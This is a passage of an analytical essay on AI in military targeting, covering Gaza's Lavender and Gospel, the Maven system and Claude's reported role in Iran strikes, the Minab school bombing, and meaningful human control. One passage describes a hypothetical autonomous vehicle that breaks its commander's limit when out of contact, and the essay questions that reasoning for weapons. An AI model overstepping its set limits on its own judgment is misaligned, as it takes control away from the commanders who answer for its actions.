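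She also has to decide what the machine does when a permission lapses, and stopping costs more in some settings than in others:

| Setting | What a person can fix beforehand | What may happen if the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack | Areas, hours, kinds of threat, number of launches | The missile hits the ship |
| Network under attack | Which computers the software may disconnect | The attack spreads |
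| Weapon without a radio link | Target or area, and how long to search | The target escapes |

Stopping will often be the better default for a weapon without a link, since commanders can usually send another. A ship has no safe default, because holding fire protects friendly aircraft but exposes the crew, as it did on the Stark. The captain therefore has to choose in advance which mistake to risk.

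If control returns to the crew instead, they take over at the hardest moment, in a situation nobody planned for. Hawley wants training built on difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it. In the 2006 test of improved Patriot software and the new command cell, he still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft that resembled those of 2003. In 2017, he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events went off-script.

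## What happened when AI helped to choose targets in Gaza and Iran?

The Patriot and Aegis crews had only seconds or minutes to decide because something was already flying towards them. Staff deciding which buildings to bomb can usually take hours or days. In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, armed forces used software to choose targets far faster than that. Much of what the public knows about this comes from anonymous officers and officials. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that without privileged access it is difficult to identify what such a system contributed to a particular use of force.

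### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender picks out people. The most detailed accounts of both come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The Israeli military confirmed the outline for Gospel in November 2023, when it wrote that the system produces targets quickly and gives a recommendation to an intelligence researcher, whose own identification should match it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas people had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. He did not say how many mistakes were made. One of Abraham's sources said that staff worked from a checklist,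 had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced.

According to Abraham, Lavender gave nearly every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% correct, and the army then approved Lavender for wide use. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the person was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when he went home. Abraham's sources said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

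The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it does not strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians relative to the military advantage. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing what its rules require and Abraham's sources were describing what they did.

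If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrong. The sources mentioned mistakes involving police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once been a militant's. Checking that the target is male would catch these mistakes only when the person was a woman. A 20-second check of this kind does not seem to be the independent examination that the military describes.

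The process in Abraham's account closely resembles machine-centred design, with software making the list and a person filling a narrow role at the end. But his sources also said that the policy came first. After the attack of 7 October, commanders decided to treat every member of the armed wings as a target for assassination, whatever their rank, and analysts could not vet that many people by hand. The army could have used the same scores but spent an hour checking each name, or refused to bomb junior militants in their family homes. Its decisions about tempo and how many civilian deaths to accept would have killed bystanders even if the list had been made by hand. The software produced a list long enough to carry out such a policy at scale.

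### How Maven grew

The US system began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 for the much smaller job of finding objects in drone video, the task that had taken Vreeland so many hours at the Iraqi depot. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for recent strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, says this was the first time the US military had publicly declared such use in individual strikes. Sources reported up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

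By 2026 the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, covered most of the steps from collecting sensor data to carrying out a strike. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike packages, according to Air Force Times. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a user can move a detection into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas quotes him in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* as saying that people used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems.

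Some of the work Maven replaced was clerical, such as copying coordinates from one program to another, which requires no judgement. But the new workflow also suggests and ranks targets, which affects what a commander considers first. The workflow had machine-centred origins, although soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps later did a lot to reshape it.

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Claude partly powers the American version of Maven, which suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates as planners prepared for Iran. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*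 (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

These accounts are consistent if Claude summarised the material and other parts of Maven made the list. The Decoder may have credited Claude with the work of the whole system. Summarising can still influence the choice of targets, because an officer has no reason to look for a school if the summary omits the only report of it.

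Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. That limit would not have ruled out the use the newspapers describe, because a system that recommends targets for people to approve is not fully autonomous. The company's limits nevertheless led to a lawsuit, and by March 2026 the administration had called them a supply-chain risk and was replacing Claude with other models.

### A thousand targets in a day

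The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which relies mainly on unnamed officials. By 11 March, Central Command put its total at 5,500 targets, and an Israeli military official told The Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The Intercept (2026) reports that Airwars found both countries had hit far fewer sites in the opening days of their other recent campaigns.

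General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said that his staff had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it in Iran. Cooper said that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Several teams worked on the target lists, and the United States had been collecting Iranian targets for decades. The Israeli military spoke of "thousands of hours" of joint preparation. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but that would be true only if one person had made all the decisions in turn on the day itself. Time was shortest in the weeks before the war, when staff had to recheck years of old records while planners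 added hundreds of new locations.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

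Satellite images show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. Later images show a football pitch, play markings and painted walls. The preliminary US investigation found that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data. The New York Times traced the data to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose target coding still labelled the building as military. Officials told the newspaper in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

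Later reports describe several occasions on which somebody could have caught it:

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed | The note stayed in a tool with no link to the main target database | Old data systems |
| Staff updated records before the war | They began with mobile and more dangerous targets, and left many fixed sites | Tempo |
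| The target-development platform warned that records needed rechecking | Senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency" | Tempo and policy |
| A civilian-harm team could have reviewed the site | Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it | Policy |
| Staff used Maven to prepare the target list | Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Design and training |

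The second and third rows come from CNN's reporting, as summarised by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The last two come from the Los Angeles Times, whose sources say that staff fed the site, still wrongly classified, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that the site "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets".

That goes further than anything officials had said in March, but it doesn't establish that Maven nominated the school. The building was apparently recorded as a military target long before Maven processed it, so the software did not discover it. Maven may have moved the building up the list because it matched the aim of crippling the Revolutionary Guard's navy, or planners may have chosen it themselves and used Maven only to organise the list. The published accounts do not reveal who or what recommended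 it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* refers to an AI-generated target list but says it is unclear whether AI played a part in the strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence. It also said there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract's description.

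The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. By early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections. On 22 November there was still no official explanation, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that relays The Atlantic. The Russian report also gives the Pentagon's count of 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks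 of the war.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack, and so a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### How much of this was design?

Outdated records can lead a military to bomb the wrong building even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director blamed an overstretched workforce for maintaining the databases poorly, and officials have said something similar about Minab.

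As with the Air Force's planning software, a higher volume at the same error rate means more mistakes. If 1% of the records in a database wrongly describe a civilian building as military, and Maven adds no errors of its own, a staff that approves a thousand targets a day will still hit ten such buildings daily unless it also checks the records better.

If CNN's sources are right, the target-development platform already warned that some records were out of date, and commanders knowingly went ahead. A design team that started from the commander's task would surely have found that, before approving a building as a target, she needs to know how old the evidence is and whether anyone has questioned it. But that analysis would have given commanders information they already had. Tempo and policy therefore explain this part of the failure much better than the order of design does.

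The warnings might still have been in the wrong place. An alert in the program that stores target records is of little use to an officer who approves targets in another program, unless the alert is transferred with the target. It is unclear from public reports whether the age of the Minab record appeared anywhere in Maven.

Design better explains why staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence. Some officers thought the software was checking for it, the company thought the government was, and the government had cut most of its specialists in this work. Patriot's tactical director made a similar mistake in 2003 when he thought "ready" meant a step before firing. A written plan of who does what, as in human-centred design, might have exposed the gap. A competent test of a machine-centred system might also have exposed it, if the testers had planted a ten-year-old record to see whether anyone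 noticed.

The analyst's note from 2019 is the clearest example of a problem with old infrastructure. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its AI-powered replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Neither order of design would have helped a reviewer whose system wasn't connected to the tool that held the note. Starting from the commander's task might have helped the Pentagon see why the connection was urgent, but in 2020 its auditors had already reported long-standing deficiencies.

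### Software that looks for mistakes

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error. People missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite pictures, as well as public information about the school, including its appearance in Iranian business listings. Normally, he says, reviewers check each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images if something seems odd. But a reviewer who looks only at a current image and believes the site is a naval compound may see nothing odd about a wall, and so may not ask for the comparison.

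Running that comparison on every target would follow the advice of Fitts and colleagues that machines should monitor people, and nobody would have to become suspicious first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. The checking software flags 8 of these, and also flags 5% of the other 990:

$$8 + 0.05 \times 990 \approx 58$$

Reviewers who give each flagged target half an hour need 29 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list, and have a chance to stop eight of the ten mistakes. They could use some of the time saved to check a sample of the unflagged targets, because the other two mistakes are among them.

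Since the strike, Palantir has added a check to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify a target. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the check has already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. The War on the Rocks essay goes further and proposes using AI as a permanent "red team" to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

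A checker needs to use different information than the system it checks. If both rely on the same DIA record, both will identify the school as a naval building. Commanders also have to act on the flags, and in Iran they reportedly set aside the flags they had.

Better checking could also reduce the share of mistaken strikes without reducing their number. If software cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5% while a military increases its strikes from 1,000 to 3,000, mistaken strikes rise from 10 to 15. Albergotti thinks that military AI, like self-driving cars, may prove safer than people, but concedes that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. Neither Israel nor the United States has published figures that would let outsiders work out whether these systems raised or lowered harm, either per strike or in total.

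Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, takes a position between the two camps. He told The Washington Post that anybody who thinks AI will "magically solve the fog and friction of war" is lying. He also sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. He says targeting declined as a career over two decades, and that he could already barely find people to do it in 2017. Software can draft a target list in minutes, but specialists are still needed to recognize doubtful entries.

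### The records that would settle it

Most of the open questions concern facts that the two militaries probably hold already:

| Question | Records for Minab | Records for Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Did software put the target forward? | Maven's log for the site, with its source database and whoever or whatever placed it on the first-day list | Each person's Lavender score, and the cut-off in use that day |
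| What could the reviewer see? | The images, summaries and warnings on each screen | The evidence that came with each name |
| How long did the review take? | The times at which each officer opened and approved the file | The same |
| Who accepted the risk? | The decision to set the warnings aside, with names and reasons | The orders on civilian deaths and on strikes at home |
| How often were targets wrong? | Full damage assessments for the opening strikes | The original sample check, and reviews after strikes |

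Investigators could learn from the Minab log whether Maven nominated the school, but not whether a system designed from the commander's task would have spared it. For that, they would also need Maven's development records, to find out whether anybody had asked commanders what they needed to know about the age of a target, and whether checking it was ever a requirement. The Pentagon could then replay the February target list with new staff, half using Maven as it was and half using a version designed around that question, and count how many in each group stopped when they reached the school.

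Israel's records could help separate the effects of the software from those of the policy if the score cut-off, the review rules and the limits on civilian deaths changed on different dates. If deaths per strike jumped when commanders raised the limit, while Lavender and the review stayed the same, the higher limit would be the likelier cause. If the share of wrongly marked people grew when someone lowered the cut-off, that would suggest the fault lay with the list and whoever set the cut-off.

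## Who judges, and who answers for the result?

Logs from Minab or Gaza could show who approved a target and when, but not whether that person was in a position to judge the strike or could fairly be blamed for it. The law of armed conflict is fairly definite about what somebody has to judge before an attack, but much less clear about who should answer for the result when software has done most of the targeting work.

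### Three judgments about a barn

Attackers must make three legal judgments. Under the rule of distinction, they may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. Under proportionality, they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

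The brigade commander therefore has to judge whether the barn holds a launcher now, whether destroying it justifies the danger to the people in the farmhouse, and whether using a smaller weapon or striking later would reduce that danger. A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. She may not bomb a barn that holds only hay, however badly she needs to stop the rockets, and even if she is certain the launcher is there, the harm to the people next door could still be excessive.

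*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), combines the organisation's own observations with a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, whose views are his own. In its observations, the ICRC holds that people must make these determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a program. Because commanders have to assess information from all available sources, it accepts that software can help, but it also thinks a single system's output is unlikely to be enough to decide whether an object is a military objective.

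The two designs put a person in very different positions to make these judgments:

| | Commander, with a system built around her decision | Operator, at the end of the detector's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| What she knows | Why the staff suspect the barn, how old each report is, who lives in the farmhouse | The label, the score, a small picture and the matched aircraft |
| What she can question | The identification, the choice of munition, the lawyer's reasoning | Whether the picture fits the label |
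| What she can refuse | The target, the weapon, the hour, or any strike at all | This nomination |

The operator can partly judge distinction, because she can see whether the object in the picture looks like a launcher. She can't weigh proportionality, because the farmhouse lies outside the picture and nobody has told her how much destroying this launcher matters to the brigade. She can press "reject" as a precaution, but she can't ask for a smaller bomb or suggest waiting until dark. Somebody else may have made the judgments she can't, but her approval of the strike doesn't show that anyone did.

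The table compares a careful version of one design with a crude version of the other. Engineers could show the operator more of the situation and add a button that delays the strike until nightfall. A commander whose staff are in a hurry may know little more than what they choose to tell her.

Software can also appear to have made a judgment when it has only done a calculation. Holland Michel gives the example of a program that calculates whether a weapon's blast will reach a civilian building. Staff may treat a favourable answer as proof that they took care, although the program can't account for a family that has just come home. He adds, citing US assessments of strikes in Syria in 2017, that planners may adjust a strike until the estimated harm falls. They may want to protect people, but the adjusting can distract them from asking whether to strike at all.

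A good result doesn't prove that anybody judged well. Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes, all recommended by software, that harm no civilians. He argues that if nobody in the chain of command understood the software and they trusted it only because of its record, that record alone can't show that they met their legal obligations. The law concerns what attackers could reasonably expect from the information they had. The same principle protects a commander who checked carefully and still killed someone whose presence she couldn't have discovered.

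### What happens before the approval

Critics of the approval button often argue that the important judgments come before it. Holland Michel describes systems that merge steps which different people used to carry out, until the remaining person decides only whether to trust the output. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) similarly warns that a person at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on the last step draws attention away from how others prepared the data.

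Human staffs also narrow a commander's options. The brigade's intelligence officers showed her one barn and probably left out a dozen other sites. But she can ask them what they left out, and an officer who feels uneasy about the barn can say so without being asked. Software can keep a list of the sites it rejected, but only if its developers designed it to.

Removing people from the process also removes chances to notice a mistake. Suppose that five people handle the barn's file, and each has a one-in-five chance of noticing that the farmhouse is occupied. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is

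$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If software with no category for houses replaces four of the people, the probability falls to 0.2. It is generous to assume that people make mistakes independently, since those who rely on the same old record tend to miss the same thing, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

Some evidence from the field suggests that automation can remove useful context. Holland Michel cites a 1997 study of automatic target recognition in three exercises and in Bosnia. The study found that the software tended to increase operators' workload. They had lost the history and surroundings they normally used to decide.

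Bode argues that when people work with AI, agency, which she defines as the capacity to make choices and act, is distributed between them and the machine. She places each working arrangement on a spectrum by how much room it leaves for human choice, and wants armed forces to map where their practices lie and which way they are moving. She suggests that a shift towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets.

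Bode's account supports Dekker and Woods's point that a new machine changes the work around it. A team would therefore need to study the task again after people have used the system for a while, whichever order of design it followed. The account is less helpful for assigning blame, because a court can't try a relationship between an officer and a program. Bode recognises this difficulty and notes that international law is built around human responsibility.

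### Blame without power

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame for something over which she had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the machine.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators in the control room thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

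Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room did not directly display the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. A presidential commission described such problems but still wrote that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

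The barn's operator is in a similar position. The log would record her name and the 45 seconds she spent on the site, but probably not the name of the engineer who cropped the picture to save bandwidth. But blame doesn't always stay with the nearest person. Patriot's tactical director, for example, wasn't punished for the loss of the Navy jet. Elish studied well-known accidents and their press coverage, so her work can show how a moral crumple zone forms but not how often.

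Alternatively, nobody may answer for the result. Holland Michel fears that people will come to see harm caused by a system's hidden flaws as nobody's fault, as they might when a rifle jams. Responsibility may also be spread among so many people that each can deny being fully responsible. He cites research suggesting that operators who don't expect to answer for errors are probably worse at spotting them, so excusing every operator could harm the quality of decisions as well as fairness.

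In his Modern War Institute essay, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, proposes a middle course between these outcomes. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same scale to those who design, buy, test and deploy AI. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault. This seems fairer than blaming only the operator, but it works only if investigators can identify everyone who made a relevant choice.

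Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, use the term "integrators" for an easily missed group, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators explain to developers what users need and to users what the software can do. Nobody notices them when they do their job well, and when something goes wrong, people usually speak of "design faults" or "user error", neither of which describes a failure to connect developers with users.

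Müller and colleagues use an example from the Second World War to show that a mathematically sound code can still fail because of how people use it. Japanese forces repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover that they planned to attack the island. Müller and colleagues believe better integration would have taught users to vary the codewords.

Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, but a strike involves the same kind of work. Somebody decides how much of each picture to send and whether a warning in one program appears in the next. Either order of design can involve this work, since a team that starts from the commander's task may still buy a finished detector and have to connect it.

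Integrators may also have little power. Some are outside consultants, and a senior officer can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues want armed forces to treat integration as a safety-critical job, with its own training, direct discussions with users and clear rules on accountability. Without these changes, holding integrators responsible too could create another crumple zone. An integrator who warned a colonel about the cropped picture and was told to leave it shouldn't be blamed for the farmhouse.

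### When is control meaningful?

Philosophers have tried to say what kind of control would make it fair to hold people responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*:

- **Tracking.** The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
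- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person has to understand both how the system works and what is morally at stake.

Suppose the commander wants to spare the people in the farmhouse. If the detector has no category for houses, the barn gets the same score and place on the list whether or not the farmhouse is there, so the software fails to track her reason. An approval button can correct this only if the person pressing it can see the house.

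Tracing can fail even when every form has a name on it. A programmer may know that the score of 0.91 is unreliable in winter without knowing that anybody uses it to choose targets near houses. The commander may know about the houses but not about the winter problem. Tracing can succeed only if one of them learns, before the strike, what the other knows.

Neither condition requires design to start in a particular place or a person to give approval at the last moment. A captain who sets limits on automatic fire the night before could meet both, if she understands the settings and the system responds to the facts that matter to her. An officer who approves each target in 20 seconds could fail both. Starting from the human task makes it more natural to ask the commander for her reasons, but engineers who already have a detector could ask her just as well.

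The conditions do not settle whose reasons are relevant, so a designer who applies the tracking condition still faces the hard question of which reasons deserve priority. A commander may want to spare the farmhouse while her government wants the rockets stopped almost regardless of the harm, and a system that responds perfectly to the reasons of one will act against the wishes of the other.

### From control to command

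In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that control is the wrong aim for increasingly autonomous machines. They borrow the title phrase from Devitt but redefine it using mission command, a doctrine in which commanders set the purpose, limits and desired result and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Machines would receive orders in much the same way. Constant supervision, they argue, takes away the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

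They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and puts concealment ahead of speed. She also tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander but is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour without an answer. She approves the detour when the message reaches her.

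The authors treat the vehicle's decision to exceed its limit as a success because it served the commander's wider intent. That seems sensible for an ambulance, but the same reasoning is much more worrying for a weapon. Suppose a drone is ordered to stop the rockets and not to strike within 100 metres of a house. If it loses contact and finds a launcher 60 metres from the farmhouse, it could also serve the wider aim by breaking the limit. A weapon therefore needs some limits that it may never break for the sake of its mission, and the commander has to say which ones. The ambulance story doesn't test limits of this kind.

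Hepworth and colleagues propose basing accountability on the controls and norms of the whole military unit, whereas other approaches concentrate on one person's ability to intervene. Their proposal fits the way armed forces work and could reduce the risk of a crumple zone. It fits less well with the law as the ICRC describes it, under which individuals and their commanders answer for legal determinations. A unit that carries out a bad strike can change its procedures but can't stand trial for a war crime. Hepworth and colleagues insist that people remain accountable throughout, but their example doesn't show which person would answer if the vehicle took the wrong detour and the soldier died.

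### The white van

All these proposals assume that human judgment is worth protecting. Santoro disputes part of that assumption. He asks the reader to imagine soldiers who know little beyond a report of a threat connected with a white van. A white van then appears, which may be carrying explosives or furniture.

The usual argument is that only a person on the scene can read the situation from how the van moves, the time of day and the van's distance from known threats. Santoro replies that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and tiredness affect.

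Santoro takes seriously the objection that no dataset can prepare a model for a fight because every fight is different, but thinks the same problem applies to people. If a model trained on extensive operational data can't cope with a new situation, Santoro doubts that one frightened person with seconds to decide would do better.

Santoro then turns to the two possible errors, missing a real bomb and attacking an innocent driver. No system can eliminate both, so somebody has to decide how to balance them. In his view, that decision belongs in doctrine and the rules of engagement, where commanders and politicians can make it in advance and answer for it. Otherwise each operator sets the balance under pressure, and a driver's risk of being attacked depends on who is on duty. He would have operators monitor the system for signs that it is going wrong in general, and he regards late overrides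 of individual decisions as the least reliable safeguard.

The argument is persuasive where the person has only the information the machine has. Santoro states this condition when he rejects relying on an operator who has no more information than the system. But a soldier at a checkpoint may recognise the driver. Vreeland relied on weeks of watching the adobe house by the Euphrates before the strike, and no program had recorded those observations in a usable form. Engineers could in principle have built his knowledge into a model, but that wouldn't have helped anybody on the day of the strike.

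People can also stop the van, send a patrol or wait instead of choosing between "bomb" and "furniture". A model could recommend waiting too, if its designers gave it that option. Comparing the accuracy of people and machines on a single forced choice therefore leaves out some of the best decisions available.

Deciding the balance in advance doesn't mean using the same cut-off everywhere. Let $B$ be the good done by stopping a real bomb, and $d$ the harm done by killing innocent people in the van. Suppose that $n$ bystanders stand close enough to die in the strike, each death costing $h$. If $p$ is the probability that the van carries a bomb, a strike does more good than harm only if

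$$pB > (1-p)\,d + nh, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{d + nh}{B + d}$$

With the invented values $B = 20$, $d = 5$ and $h = 2$, the threshold is 0.2 on an empty road and 0.6 with five people nearby. With ten it reaches 1, so even certainty would not justify the strike. A government could set the values beforehand, as Santoro wants, but a person or machine at the scene still has to count the bystanders.

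The empty road example also shows why weighing costs and benefits can't replace the legal judgments. The formula would allow a strike on a van that is 80% likely to be innocent, but distinction requires much stronger grounds for believing that the van is a military target. A lawful system would need a separate minimum for $p$, which policymakers could also set in advance.

Santoro's criticism of operators' present role is more convincing than his alternative, which is the passive monitoring that Fitts and colleagues warned against. A monitor would also be slow to notice some failures. For example, if the share of mistaken strikes rises from 1% to 2%, that adds only one mistake per hundred strikes, and days may pass before anyone learns that a strike was a mistake. Santoro gives no data for either role.

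Most of his argument concerns the approval step and does not refute the case for starting design from the human task. Deciding how many missed bombs to accept to spare an innocent driver is itself a human decision task. The decision belongs to a minister or a senior commander, who has weeks to make it and can ask for advice. Designers who started from that task would want to know who holds the authority, what that person understands about the model, and how that person would find out if the balance was wrong.

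The argument does count against a narrower kind of human-centred design, in which a team accepts the operator's present job and only improves the screen she uses in the last few seconds before a decision. It also weakens the claim that people should make every targeting decision because they judge better in combat. The legal reason for involving people still holds, because those who plan and decide on attacks must make the legal determinations whether or not they recognise vehicles better than a model does.

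### Is human-centred design more ethical?

The human at the centre of a "human-centred" design is the commander, so the term isn't the moral praise it sounds like. The family in the farmhouse doesn't use the system, so no task analyst will interview them about what they need from it. Their interests affect the design only if the commander or the designers take them into account, or the law requires it.

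A system designed around the commander's task also serves her aims. If she is willing to kill a junior fighter's neighbours in order to kill him, a careful team could study that decision and build a system with clear displays that helps her carry it out quickly. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, commanders had already chosen to target every member of the armed wings. Better decision support might have reduced misidentifications, but it wouldn't have protected the relatives of people the army identified correctly.

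A machine-centred system can be much more restrained than the commander's carefully designed one. For example, a detector might nominate only launchers that a camera has filmed firing within the last ten minutes, and never one within 200 metres of a building. Even if nobody studied the commander's work and the operator has only a button, this system would never nominate the barn, and it could easily harm fewer civilians. But it would also leave a launcher in the barn able to fire on the town again, so strict limits can also lead to deaths.

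The restraint in that example comes from people, since somebody chose the ten minutes and the 200 metres. This matters for responsibility because there is a choice to examine and a person to ask about it. But the restraint has little to do with whether the project began with a detector or an interview.

Reducing deaths can also conflict with improving accountability. A strict system that nobody in the brigade understands might kill fewer civilians than a commander who knows exactly what she is doing. People who judge a design by its consequences will prefer the strict system, while people who think somebody must be able to justify each death may not. No published study compares the two orders of design on either measure, so only argument supports the claim that one is more ethical.

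The strongest argument for starting from the human task is that the team must write down, before building anything, which judgments the strike requires and who will make them. A commander can still judge badly or ignore what she sees, but she can't say she didn't know about the farmhouse and the people in it if her screen showed them to her before she bombed the barn.

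## What do military rules require, and how can a buyer tell the designs apart?

Most military rules on AI set out what a finished system must allow a person to do, not where its designers should begin. Several of the best-known rules don't cover software like the barn's detector. A buyer who cares about the difference between the two designs therefore has to test for it.

### Judgment without a loop

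US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

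The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires extra approval from three senior officials for most autonomous weapons. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process, but no major new limits. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

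The directive comes closer to the machine-centred order. It starts with a weapon, classifies it by what it does after activation, and sets out what people must be able to do with it. Some of its requirements concern users, such as an interface that trained operators can readily understand. But a team could meet every requirement without describing the commander's decision.

In the first part of "Losing the Loop", Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. The directive is less strict than that, because it explains how to get approval for weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. An officer who relied on their reading would believe the assurance Chapa kept hearing at conferences.

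### A revision due in September

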